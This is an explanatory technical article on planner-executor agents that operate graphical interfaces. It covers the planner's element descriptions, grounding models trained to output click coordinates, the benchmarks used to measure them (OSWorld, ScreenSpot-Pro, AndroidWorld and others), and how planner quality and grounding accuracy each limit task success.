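# Planner-executor agents for graphical interfaces, and how planner quality limits task success

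## What is a planner-executor agent for graphical interfaces?

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is an AI system that operates software as a person does, through the screen, mouse and keyboard. A user gives it a task in ordinary language, such as adding page numbers to a document or renting the cheapest truck on a website, and the agent carries it out using the application's menus and buttons. A planner-executor agent divides this work between a planner model, which reads the screen and decides the next step, and an executor model, which finds the right place on the screen and acts there. The design took shape around 2024, when the models that were best at deciding what to do were very bad at locating where on the screen to do it.

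### The loop

Nearly every such agent runs the same cycle. A program around the model, called the framework, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the task. The model replies with an action, which the framework carries out before taking a new screenshot and repeating the cycle. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used desktop environment in which the model writes each action as a line of Python. For example, click(300, 540) clicks at those pixel coordinates, and hotkey('ctrl', 'c') copies. Three special commands let the model wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible.

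Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write the cycle as the formula aₜ = π(sₜ, T, a₁ … aₜ₋₁). The next action aₜ depends on the current page sₜ, the task T and the agent's earlier actions, and π is the agent's rule for choosing. The formula omits earlier screens, and in practice most of them are discarded. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, let their web agent keep its full history of thoughts and actions but only the three latest screens, because too many old pages can confuse the model. So the agent has to record in words anything it will need later from an earlier screen.

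An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the first screenshot until the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the step limit, the maximum number of actions allowed. Xie's and He's teams both set that limit at 15 in their first experiments. The success rate is the share of tasks whose final state passes the test's check. A near miss usually scores zero, although some OSWorld tasks give partial credit.

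### Planner, grounding model, actor

The planner is the model that reads the task, the history and the current screen and decides the next step. In the truck rental task, it might answer that the agent should click the "Find Your Truck" button. Its wording for the button is the element description. A grounding model receives only this description and the same screenshot, and returns the point to click without needing the user's reason for renting a truck.

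Zheng and colleagues break an action into an element (the thing on the page to act on), an operation (whether to click it or type into it) and a value (the text to enter). Simple text parsing recovers the operation and the value reasonably well from the planner's sentence. Finding the element is the hard part, and the only part a grounding model handles.

In some systems, the second model also decides which action to take. *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which the planner provides a plan and a current subgoal, and an actor chooses the concrete action based on the task, the plan and the screen. "Executor" covers both grounding models and actors. The difference matters when researchers estimate how much the planner contributes, because an actor can make up for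 a vague subgoal or carry out a good one badly, while a grounding model has little room to do either.

The alternative to a planner-executor agent is a single-model agent, which papers often call a native agent, where one model both plans and outputs the screen coordinates. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the trade-off in *MMBench-GUI*. A split system can use the best available model for each job, but its developers have to make the parts work together. A single model learns both jobs in the same training, so the two abilities fit together more naturally.

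### Why developers split the work

Early agents mostly avoided pointing. They read a text version of the screen, either a web page's HTML or the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen elements that exists mainly for assistive tools such as screen readers. The model picked an element from this text, and the framework already had its location.

This approach depends on the quality of the text. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, point out that the text is hard to obtain on iOS and in many desktop programs, that it is long yet leaves out layout and icons, and that its format varies by platform. Zheng and colleagues found that the 423 HTML elements on a page of the truck rental site came to 186,490 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), while the screenshot took 1,445. Accessibility trees are shorter but depend on developers labelling their pages properly.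 Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*, cite a survey of the top million websites in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, with an average of 56.8 per page.

Text could still be competitive where the labels were good. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) found in *AndroidWorld* that their phone agent generally did no better with both screenshots and text than with text alone.

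An agent that works from pixels alone has to produce coordinates, and the general models of 2024 were very bad at this. When Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of the time, to click on elements described in words, it hit 16.2% of them. Gou and colleagues report 18.3% for its successor, GPT-4o. Yet these models could often choose the right action. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4V completed about half of a set of live web tasks when a person located the elements it described. They also tried drawing numbered boxes on the screenshot and asking for a box number instead of coordinates, but GPT-4V would describe the right button and then give the wrong number, or refer to a box that didn't exist.

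Gou and colleagues defend a separate grounding model as a lasting design rather than a stopgap. They argue that the web has over a billion sites, with odd icons and local jargon, and that no single model is likely to learn them all, however large it is. A small grounding model can learn a new domain without the large model being retrained. This argument is partly a forecast, and single-model agents have improved a great deal since. Their practical argument is stronger. Training one model to both plan and ground requires recordings of whole tasks, which are expensive to collect. Grounding alone requires only screenshots with labelled elements, and Gou and colleagues generated most of theirs automatically from web pages. Separating the models also lets researchers change one while keeping the other fixed, and measure the effect on the success rate.

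### Recorded paths and real outcomes

There are two quite different ways to test these agents, and they can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

An offline test starts from a recording of a person doing the task. The agent sees each recorded screen in turn and proposes an action, which the test compares with what the person did. Mind2Web, a collection of over 2,000 web tasks, and AndroidControl, a similar collection for phones, both work this way. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and they score every step. But most tasks have more than one solution, and a planner that opens a menu where the person used the search box gets a zero for that step, even if the menu would have worked. The agent also never sees the results of its own mistakes, because the next recorded screen appears whatever it does.

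An online test runs the agent in a working system and checks the outcome. Zheng and colleagues tested the same agents offline and online on 90 tasks. Their GPT-4V agent completed 3.3% of tasks offline and 37.8% on live websites. FLAN-T5, a smaller language model they had trained on Mind2Web's recordings, completed 4.4% offline and 8.9% live. The smaller model probably came out slightly ahead offline because its training had taught it to follow the kind of path that human annotators take. Offline tests therefore count some good plans as planning errors, which is a serious bias when trying to determine whether planners or grounding models are at fault.

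Online tests are slow. Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Windows Agent Arena* that running a few hundred tasks one after another takes a day or more, at 10 to 20 steps per task and 10 to 30 seconds per step. A failed episode also doesn't show which component failed, so someone has to review the run to find out.

### The tests

Four online tests supply most of the whole-task results in this field.

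| Test | Tasks | What decides success | Human success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 369, on an Ubuntu desktop | A script for each task inspects the final state | 72.36% | Xie and colleagues |
| WindowsAgentArena | 154, on Windows | A script for each task inspects the final state | 74.5% | Bonatti and colleagues |
| AndroidWorld | 116, in 20 phone apps | Code reads the state of the device | 80.0% | Rawles and colleagues |
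| WebVoyager | 643, on 15 live websites | A person or a model judges the screenshots and the answer | – | He and colleagues |

OSWorld's evaluation scripts check only the result of a task. For a task about deleting Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, found that the typical task takes about six actions and that about 8% are deliberately impossible, in which case the agent should say so. It also found that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with scripts. This weakens OSWorld as evidence about grounding, because an agent that writes good code can raise its score without getting better at clicking.

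The tasks have also changed over time. In July 2025 the benchmark's own team released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) lists more than 300 fixes, for websites that had changed, instructions with several readings, and scripts that rejected correct solutions. The new version replaced the old one in place, and many papers still write just "OSWorld" for it. By Epoch AI's count another 10% or so of the instructions changed after that release, and about 10% of tasks still contain serious errors. Small differences between scores from different months therefore mean little. The step limit matters too: on the corrected version OpenAI's o3 model scored anywhere from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it could take. (OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab announced in June 2026, is a separate test. Epoch AI describes 108 tasks that take a skilled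 person a median of about 1.6 hours each.)

Bonatti and colleagues adapted about two thirds of WindowsAgentArena's tasks from OSWorld, so agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker confirmation than it looks.

AndroidWorld randomises the details of its tasks. An agent might have to create a calendar event or send a text message, and the title, date or phone number changes from run to run, which makes memorised solutions much less useful. The benchmark checks success by reading the device's own records, such as its message database. One weakness, as *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out, is that no automatic procedure confirms beforehand that every random combination is feasible.

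WebVoyager is the loosest of the four tests. Its tasks are questions to answer on real sites, and only 22.3% of them have a stable answer that the test's makers could list in full. He et al. relied mainly on human judges, then showed that GPT-4V, looking at the screenshots, agreed with people 85.3% of the time. Later users changed the rules. *Surfer 2* (2025) uses 590 tasks, takes a majority vote of three GPT-4o judgements and runs the Google tasks on Bing, while Wu et al. use only four of the sites in their main comparison. WebVoyager scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

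The ScreenSpot benchmarks mainly test pointing. Each item gives the model one screenshot and one instruction, and the model's single click is correct if it lands inside the target's box. The task involves no sequence of actions and little planning. Some planning remains because the original instructions usually describe a function, such as "close" for the X in a window's corner, and the model has to work out which element performs it. Gou and colleagues therefore added a variant in which a planner first turns the instruction into an element description, as it would in a working agent.

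Cheng and colleagues released the original ScreenSpot with over 1,200 instructions for phones, desktops and web pages. ScreenSpot-V2 keeps the format but corrects labelling errors (*GUI-Libra*, 2026). The much harder *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has 1,581 full-screen images from professional programs such as Photoshop and AutoCAD, as well as office software and operating systems. Its average target fills 0.07% of the screen, against 2.01% in the original. At the set's average resolution, given in *FocusUI* (2026), that is a square about 63 pixels wide on a screen more than 3,000 pixels across. When ScreenSpot-Pro was released, the best grounding model scored 18.9%. *FocusUI* also describes OSWorld-G, a set of 564 single-click items taken from OSWorld, some of which test whether the model will refuse.

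### Which part holds success back?

ScreenSpot measures how often a model finds an element that someone has described, while the success rate on OSWorld also depends on everything else the agent has to do. Gou and colleagues distinguish planning errors from grounding errors when they classify failures. In a planning error, the planner chose a wrong step, or described an element that was wrong, missing from the screen or impossible to identify from the description. In a grounding error, the description was correct but the click went to the wrong point.

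Researchers disagree about which part of the agent limits task success. Cheng and colleagues found in 2024 that better grounding correlated with better task performance, and Wang and colleagues called precise visual grounding a core determinant of success in 2025. Wu and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the planner is the primary bottleneck and that the actor can be a much smaller model. These groups paired different planners with different executors and ran them on different tests, so each may be right about its own system. It is still unclear which part limits success under which conditions.

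## What does the planner hand to the executor at each step?

The planner gives the executor a short text instruction. It may describe the exact switch to click, or it may only set a subgoal, such as turning off screen dimming, and leave the executor to work out how to do it.

### One step in full

In *Agent S2*, Agashe, Wong and colleagues (2025) show their desktop agent trying to turn off "Dim screen when inactive" in the settings. No option with exactly that name appears on the screen. Ubuntu's *Why does my screen go dim after a while?* directs people to open the Power panel and turn off a switch labelled "Dim Screen", under "Power Saving Options".

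*GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) includes the full instructions for the planner and grounding model of the GTA1 agent, so we can follow this task message by message. Suppose the agent has used two steps to open the Settings app and click Power. The framework now sends the planner the task, a record of those two steps, the step number and limit, the latest screenshot (1920 by 1080 pixels), and a list of functions it may call, such as click, type and scroll.

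With OpenAI's o3 as the planner, the reply has three parts. Under "Observation", the planner describes the screen: the Power panel is open and the Dim Screen switch is on. Under "Thought", it reviews its progress, compares possible next actions and predicts what the best one will do. Here it might reason that no label matches the user's words, that Dim Screen is clearly the setting the user means, and that one click should turn it off. The last part is a single line of Python:

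```
agent.click('The switch in the "Dim Screen" row under "Power Saving Options", which turns screen dimming on or off', 1, 'left')
```

The text in quotation marks is the element description. The 1 is the number of clicks and 'left' is the mouse button. The line contains no coordinates.

The framework passes the description and the same screenshot to the grounding model, but not the user's request or the planner's reasoning. Savarese and his co-authors instruct the smaller version of this model, which has seven billion parameters, to return only the coordinates of the element's centre, such as (1312, 604). The framework adds the mouse button and the number of clicks, then clicks at that point.

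Then it takes a new screenshot. If the switch is now off, the planner calls agent.done() and the episode ends. If the switch is still on, the planner has to work out why from the picture alone, because the grounding model gave no explanation and no measure of confidence. The click may have missed, or the screen may not have updated yet. The planner's instructions forbid it to repeat an action that has just failed, so it has to change the description or try something else. (GTA1 normally has the planner draft several proposals at each step and a judge model choose one, but the chosen proposal has this same form.)

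Other frameworks arrange the message differently. In Gou and colleagues' web experiments, the planner ends its reply with three lines headed ACTION, ELEMENT and VALUE. In their phone experiments, it writes the same information as JSON, a structured text format that programs can read easily. Newer formats carry more information. The planner in *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) also fills in an "Expectation" field alongside its reasoning and action. The planner in *LocalLSTC* (2026) receives its current subgoal, a condensed history, the name of the application in front and a hint about recovering from trouble, and it can reply with several actions in a row. GTA1's planner is limited to one action per reply so that it doesn't plan clicks on elements that have not yet appeared.

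### Three ways to divide the work

GTA1 and SeeAct-V both leave the executor very little to decide. Gou's team built SeeAct-V around their grounding model, UGround. They adapted it from Zheng and colleagues' SeeAct, in which the same model planned the step and then picked the element from a list. In SeeAct-V, the planner describes the element and UGround outputs its pixel coordinates as ordinary text. The same grounding model works with different planners. Gou's team ran UGround with both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Savarese's team ran GTA1 with o3 and GPT-5.

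Agent S2 has one more layer. A manager model divides the task into subgoals, such as opening the power settings and then turning off dimming. A worker model takes the first subgoal and the current screenshot and chooses actions one at a time until it reports success or failure. The manager then revises the remaining subgoals. The worker is partly an actor, because it receives a subgoal and picks the action, and partly a planner, because it writes the element description. In the main experiments, the same language model served as both manager and worker, so replacing it changed both.

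The worker also chooses who will do the grounding. Agashe and colleagues give it three "experts":

- The visual expert is an ordinary grounding model. It takes the screenshot and a description and returns a point.
- The text expert handles selections that have to start and end at exact words. The worker supplies the first and last phrases of the passage, and optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images, finds where they are.
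- The spreadsheet expert takes a list of cells and values, for example "Profit" for cell D1, and writes them into the file through a programming interface. It doesn't point at anything.

In one example, the user wants the last paragraph of a document struck through. The worker first sends the visual expert an instruction to select the paragraph. When that fails, it switches to the text expert, which selects the exact words.

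Agashe's team ran the agent with and without this routing on 65 OSWorld tasks. Routing raised the success rate from 27.69% to 30.77% with a limit of 15 steps, and from 33.85% to 38.46% with a limit of 50. These gains amount to only two and three tasks, which could easily be luck. The team also reran tasks in which the agent had used one of the special experts, this time without that expert. Success on the subtasks fell from 70.6% to 65.2% without the text expert and from 73.7% to 69.4% without the spreadsheet expert. The agent did better with the experts in all four comparisons, so they probably help a little, mainly in office software.

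Planners can differ in how well they choose which expert handles a step. With 50 steps, Agent S2 did better on office tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.06%) than with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet (25.64%), although the newer model was slightly ahead overall. Agashe and colleagues found that the older model had called the text and spreadsheet experts almost twice as often. Both models had the same experts available, so the difference in grounding seems to come from planning.

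Planner-actor systems leave more to the executor. Wu and colleagues define theirs with two formulas:

Pₜ = Planner(Q, Oₜ, Mₜ)

Aₜ = Actor(Q, Pₜ, Oₜ, A)

Q is the task, Oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, and Mₜ is material from memory, including summaries of earlier successful runs. Pₜ is a short plan and the next subgoal, A is the list of available actions, and Aₜ is the one the actor chooses. A grounding model in the same notation would be (x, y) = G(Oₜ, dₜ), where dₜ is the element description. This model doesn't receive Q, so it can't check whether the description makes sense for the task.

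On the dimming task, Wu's planner might write only "turn off screen dimming". The actor would then have to identify the Dim Screen switch as the element to click. Like the early text-based agents, Wu's actor picks an element from the accessibility tree. It answers with the element's number, so it wouldn't have to find the switch's pixels.

| Decision | SeeAct-V and GTA1 | Agent S2 | Wu and colleagues |
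|---|---|---|---|
| What to achieve next | Planner | Manager | Planner |
| Which element to use, and how | Planner | Worker | Actor |
| Where the element is | Grounding model | One of three experts | Framework, from the accessibility tree |

An executor can also be a complete computer-use agent that could attempt the whole task by itself. *ShowUI-Aloha*, for example, can hand its planner's steps to such agents from OpenAI or Anthropic.

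The division of work between planner and executor can also vary within one project. For AndroidWorld, Savarese and colleagues gave the grounding model the user's goal and the previous actions as well as the description. With that context, training the model to reason before it answered raised the success rate from 39% to 44%, although it made little difference to pointing accuracy on recorded screens. They attribute this to the more complicated input. Another possible reason is that a grounding model given the goal can compensate for a poor description, and so do a little of the planner's job.

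### One mistake, two names

In GTA1, the planner's element description shows which model was at fault when the agent clicks the wrong element. Suppose the agent clicks "Power Saver", a power mode, when it should have clicked the Dim Screen switch. This is a planning error if the planner described Power Saver, but a grounding error if the planner described the Dim Screen switch and the grounding model placed the click on Power Saver.

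In a planner-actor system, the planner may have correctly told the actor to turn off dimming, and the actor may have picked the wrong control. A researcher would probably attribute that error to the actor, but in GTA1 the same misunderstanding of what Power Saver does counts against the planner.

This affects published failure counts. Agashe and colleagues use "planning failure" only when the manager's plan was inadequate. They record an interaction failure when the worker can't operate an element and a navigation failure when it can't find one. Gou and colleagues count any wrong element description as a planning error. Agent S2's worker writes those descriptions, so some of its interaction and navigation failures would be planning errors by Gou's definition. Planning errors would then make up a larger share of the failures in the same runs.

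Experiments that swap components have the same problem. When Wu's team uses a stronger model as the actor, the agent may get better at choosing elements, but in SeeAct-V the planner makes that choice. Their estimate of how much the actor matters therefore includes some of what Gou's team would call planning. It leaves out visual grounding almost entirely, because the actor answers with an element number and can't misclick the element it chose. Their finding that the planner matters most is good evidence about deciding what to do, but it doesn't show that pointing is unimportant for agents that work from pixels.

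The same component name can also refer to different roles in different systems. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a phone agent whose "Planner" runs only at the start of a task and when a subgoal fails. In each cycle, a separate model, the "Cortex", uses the current screen to select what to do, and an "Executor" model turns its decisions into commands. The Cortex does most of what GTA1's planner does, so upgrading only the "Planner" in each system would be two quite different experiments.

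Keeping these choices in the planner also helps users correct the agent. *Plover* (2026) presents an agent that people can correct while it works, and limits the executor to simple operations such as clicking, typing and scrolling. The reasons for each step therefore stay in the plan, where the user can read and change them. If the executor chooses the buttons, some of that reasoning is hidden from the user.

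### Actions that skip the grounding model

Many actions don't need a point on the screen. GTA1 uses Agent S2's list of actions, and the main ones divide as follows.

| Action | What the planner or worker supplies | How the agent finds the place |
|---|---|---|
| Click, scroll | An element description | Grounding model |
| Drag and drop | Descriptions of the start and the end | Grounding model, for both points |
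| Type | The text, and a description of the field if needed | Grounding model, if there is a description |
| Highlight text | The first and last phrases | OCR |
| Set spreadsheet cells | Cell addresses and values | No pointing needed |
| Press keys | The keys | No pointing needed |
| Switch application, wait, finish | A name, a time or nothing | No pointing needed |

To enter text, the framework can send the keystrokes directly if the cursor is already in the right field. Otherwise, the agent has to click the field first. SeeAct-V always inserts a click before typing, so its agent depends on the grounding model whenever it enters text. In GTA1, the planner can name a field or omit it.

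A planner can therefore compensate for a weak grounding model by choosing actions that don't need it. Savarese and colleagues instruct the planner to use keyboard shortcuts instead of clicks wherever possible. When the planner is GPT-5, they also require it to fill in spreadsheet cells by command. Some of GTA1's success on whole tasks therefore comes from steps that didn't use its grounding model.

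*CUA-Skill* (2026) describes a system that makes this a general rule. The planner selects a prepared procedure, called a skill, and fills in the details. The executor calls a grounding model only for the steps that need a screen position and runs the others directly. If the procedure has several ways to continue, the executor picks one at random by default.

Code can remove the need for pointing. GNOME's administrator guide *Dim screen when user is idle* describes a configuration key, idle-dim, that controls screen dimming. An agent with terminal access could in principle set that key to false and finish the dimming task without opening the settings. Shortcuts like this are one reason Epoch AI finds differences between OSWorld scores hard to interpret.

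### What makes a good element description

When the agent has to point to an element, the planner's wording matters a lot. Gou and colleagues distinguish visual descriptions, which give the element's appearance, type or text; positional descriptions, which give its place on the screen or its relation to something else; and functional descriptions, which give its purpose. In their example from a clothing shop's website, the same heart icon can be described as a "hollow heart button", as the button below the Pokémon shirt, or as the way to mark that shirt as a favourite.

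For the dimming task, the planner could describe the target visually ("the switch labelled Dim Screen"), by position ("the switch to the right of the words Dim Screen") or by function ("turn off automatic dimming"). The functional description is the hardest for the grounding model because it must infer which control has that effect. Positional descriptions can also be hard. To find the heart "under the Pokémon shirt", the model must recognise the shirt and match each heart to a single product.

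Planners often combine the three. Savarese and colleagues ask the planner for the element's appearance and function, and suggest adding the expected result of the click. Gou's team ask for the element's identity, its type and any text on it, in fewer than 30 words. If the screen contains several identical elements, the planner must also give the element's location.

The wording of an instruction can greatly change how often the same grounding model finds the right target. OSWorld-G, the set of single-click tests based on OSWorld, has a second version of its instructions that spells out the interface knowledge needed to find each target. These rewritten instructions raised the smaller GTA1 model's accuracy from 55.1% to 67.7% and the 32-billion-parameter version's from 65.2% to 72.2%. The smaller model with the rewritten instructions beat the larger one with the originals. In a working agent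 the planner writes this text, so a good planner makes its grounding model more accurate.

A description can also fail to identify the right element. In Gou and colleagues' review of failed cases, the most common planning error was an accurate description of the wrong element. Other descriptions were so vague that even a person couldn't tell which element the planner meant, as with "the switch on the right" on a panel with several switches. The grounding model then has to guess, and a wrong guess is still the planner's error.

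Sometimes the planner describes something that isn't on the screen. For example, it might copy the user's phrase and ask for a switch labelled "Dim screen when inactive" when no such switch exists. Most grounding models don't report that the element is missing. On OSWorld-G's refusal items, both versions of GTA1 scored 0.0%, as did most of the other models that Savarese's team list. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 38.9%. GTA1's instructions call for a pair of coordinates and include no way to report a missing element.

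The model may happen to choose Dim Screen as the closest match. If it chooses something else, the framework clicks there anyway, and the planner has to detect the mistake from the next screenshot. Agent S2's worker can rewrite a description that led to a bad click and try again, but that doesn't help if the element doesn't exist. In Agashe and colleagues' run of the dimming task, the agent had to revise its plan before it found the setting under its real name.

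## How does a grounding model find the click point, and how often does it miss?

A grounding model is usually a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) with extra training on screenshots. It divides the screenshot into small patches, converts them into tokens and processes these together with the element description. It then writes the coordinates as ordinary text, such as "[1312, 604]" for the Dim Screen switch. The model has to learn from examples which numbers correspond to which place on the screen.

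While building Microsoft's Phi-Ground models, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-Ground Tech Report*, tried an alternative to writing the click position as text. They divided each axis of the screen into 1,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The models had never seen these tokens before and performed poorly, so the team went back to writing positions in plain digits.

### Learning from labelled web pages

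Gou and colleagues trained UGround on about 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots, mostly of web pages. The recipe has three steps:

1. Render a page, take a screenshot and read each element's bounding box, the rectangle it occupies, from the browser.
2. Write a description of the element. Some of the wording comes from labels in the HTML, some from simple rules about position, and some from a vision-language model that has looked at the element.
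3. Give the model the screenshot and the description, and train it to write the coordinates of the box's centre.

The third step is supervised fine-tuning. The training compares the model's output with the correct text and raises the probability of each correct digit.

Web pages are a biased sample of interfaces. Zhang's team found that several web collections had almost no buttons on the right side of the screen, where pages usually have only a scroll bar. When the team selected its own web examples so that targets were spread evenly across the screen, accuracy rose from 31.5% to 33.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests tiny targets in professional programs.

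### A reward for hitting the box

Suppose the Dim Screen switch runs from 1288 to 1336 horizontally and from 592 to 616 vertically. Its centre is (1312, 604), but a click at (1300, 600) would work just as well. Supervised fine-tuning penalises that answer because its digits differ from the centre's. It can penalise (1912, 604) less, because only one digit is wrong, although that point is 600 pixels from the centre.

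Savarese and colleagues therefore trained GTA1 with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours the ones that work. A labelled box taken from HTML can be misaligned with the image, for instance because the page was still moving, and training would then reward the model for clicking the wrong place. So before training, they used a separate program to detect elements in the image and dropped any example whose labelled box didn't overlap enough with a detected one.

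For each remaining example, the model writes N answers. Answer n is the point (xₙ, yₙ), and its reward is:

rₙ = 1 if left ≤ xₙ ≤ right and top ≤ yₙ ≤ bottom, otherwise rₙ = 0

Here left, right, top and bottom are the edges of the element's box. The training then turns each reward into a group-normalised advantage, which measures how much better an answer did than the others in its group:

Aₙ = (rₙ − r̄) / σ

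r̄ is the average of the N rewards and σ is their standard deviation. If two of eight answers hit the switch, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each hit gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58. The training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far a single update can go. If only one of the eight hits, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

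The click reward worked better alone than with other rewards added. The smaller GTA1 model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro with the click reward alone, 46.9% with an added reward for writing out its reasoning first, and 42.2% when the added reward was instead for predicting the whole box accurately.

Savarese's team built GTA1 by further training two existing models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ScreenSpot-Pro, the first scored 42.6% and the second 55.3%, so the new training added about eight points to each. GTA1's much larger lead over UGround therefore reflects better starting models as well as a better reward.

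The reward may not always help. Zhang and colleagues tried the same kind of reinforcement learning on a model that had already had extensive supervised training, and it brought no gain. About 70% of the time, the model's answers to an example were either all right or all wrong. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of its own good and bad answers, raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy slightly, from 32.7% to 35.2%, while further supervised training reached 34.2%. Training towards the centre is a poor fit in principle, but it seems to do less harm when the model has seen enough examples.

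### From under 1% to over 90%

Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro has risen very quickly, but the older ScreenSpot-V2 now reflects little of this progress. GTA1-32B scored 95.2% on ScreenSpot-V2 in 2025, and *GroundAnything* (2026) reports 95.6% for a model published in September 2026.

The table below collects ScreenSpot-Pro results. *BiGrounder* (2026) gives the score for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a family of models built to operate interfaces. *MHVF* (2026) lists a result for GPT-5.5 used with a program that crops the screenshot. The best specialised system is *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026), which combines several grounding models. The newest scores for frontier models come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model.

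| Model | Type | ScreenSpot-Pro | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 0.8% | *BiGrounder* |
| OS-Atlas-7B | Specialised | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| UGround-V1-7B | Specialised | 31.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GTA1-7B | Specialised | 50.1% | Savarese and colleagues |
| GTA1-32B | Specialised | 63.6% | Savarese and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 72.7% | *BiGrounder* |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Specialised | 73.0% | *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* |
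| GroundAnything | Specialised | 76.0% | *GroundAnything* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| GroundCascade | Specialised, with zoom | 85.3% | Phoulady and Phoulady |
| Claude Fable 5 | General | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5 | General, with cropping | 87.9% | *MHVF* |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 92.7% | OpenAI |

The 31.1% score belongs to a later version of UGround-7B on a newer base model, though some papers label it simply "UGround-7B". The original UGround-7B scored 16.5% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

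General models did very poorly on this test in the GPT-4o period, but by late 2026 the best of them were ahead. GroundCascade led the benchmark's official leaderboard in November, but GPT-6 Astra had already scored seven points higher without any tools.

### Looking twice

Much of the recent gain among specialised models comes from zooming. The model first predicts a point on the full screenshot. The framework crops a region around that point with half the screen's width and height, enlarges it and has the model predict again. In Phoulady and Phoulady's tests, the second prediction raised the accuracy of Indeed-UI, a 32-billion-parameter model, from 73.7% to 82.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

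Zooming can also cause errors, because the crop may cut off the toolbar or panel that shows which of several similar buttons is the right one. The second look corrected 184 wrong answers and changed 42 right ones to wrong ones.

GroundCascade is designed to keep the benefit of zooming while avoiding some of the harm. If a model's points with and without zoom lie within 1% of the screen's width and height of each other, the system accepts the zoomed point. Otherwise it runs a second model, also with and without zoom, and generally favors the model whose two points agree more closely. If the two models still disagree, a final model call uses a crop containing all the candidate points. GroundCascade gets 42 more answers right out of 1,581 than the zoomed Indeed-UI model alone, and averages 2.56 model calls per click.

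An older comparison separates the effect of zooming from the effect of knowing the software. In the scores *MHVF* lists, OS-Atlas-7B rises from the 18.9% in the table to 40.2% with a zoomed second look, and to 48.1% when GPT-4o also suggests where on the screen to search. Most of the improvement came from seeing the target at a larger size, and the planner's knowledge of interfaces added the last 7.9 points.

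### What stays hard

Icons are much harder to hit than text. GTA1-32B hit 78.9% of the text targets on ScreenSpot-Pro and 38.9% of the icons. The gap was widest in creative programs such as image editors, where it hit 72.2% of text targets and 25.9% of icons. In office programs it hit 64.2% of icons. A button labelled "Export" shares a word with its description, but for an icon the model has to know what the picture means. Office icons are probably easier because they are more familiar.

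Grounding models miss tiny targets partly because of limited image resolution. Phi-Ground cuts each screenshot into tiles before processing it, and more tiles preserve more detail. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from six tiles to fifteen, one version's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 27.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro but barely changed on phone screens. The benefit faded above about 2,000 image tokens. They also shrank training screenshots and placed them on a large white background, so that the model trained on smaller elements. This raised ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 24.8% to 32.8%.

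Putting the description before the screenshot also added about three to four points on the same test. These models process their input in order, so they can use the description to locate the target while processing the image only if the description comes first.

Descriptions that depend on position used to cause many misses. On UI-Vision, a test covering everyday and professional desktop programs, the larger Phi-Ground model found 36.8% of elements from basic descriptions but only 7.6% from spatial ones. GroundCascade's figures in November 2026 were 75.7% and 69.2%, so the best systems have closed most of that gap.

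*GUI-Primitives* (2026) tests seven spatial relations with pairs of contrasting examples. Models that did better on these tended to do better on ScreenSpot-Pro, with a rank correlation of 0.74. Drawing numbered marks on the screenshot raised GPT-5's score by 57 points, while prompting models to reason step by step didn't help. This suggests that GPT-5 could often identify the right element but had trouble giving its position. In 2024, however, GPT-4V had mixed up the numbers on such marks.

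Selecting text requires an exact position, sometimes between two letters, and a miss of a few pixels changes the result. OSWorld-G's fine-grained manipulation category is the closest measure of this precision. With the clearer version of the instructions, GTA1-32B scored 70.5% in that category, compared with 83.6% for recognising elements and 84.4% for understanding layout.

A drag needs two correct points, one at the start and one at the end. If a model hit each point 85% of the time and the errors were independent, it would complete about 72% of drags. But the errors are probably related, since a model that misreads a crowded panel may miss both points. ScreenSpot-Pro and OSWorld-G score one point at a time, so neither directly measures accuracy on drags.

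### Elements that aren't there

OSWorld-G has 54 items that a model should refuse, and most grounding models of 2025 refused none of them. In the results that Savarese and colleagues collected, the scores correspond to four correct refusals for OpenCUA-32B, ten for ByteDance's general model Seed1.5-VL, and 21 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The training methods explain the zeros. Every element in UGround's web data has a location, every example in GTA1's reinforcement learning has a box, and the reward is never 1 when the model gives no point. Training therefore doesn't penalize a model for always clicking somewhere, and in use the model still clicks instead of catching the planner's mistakes.

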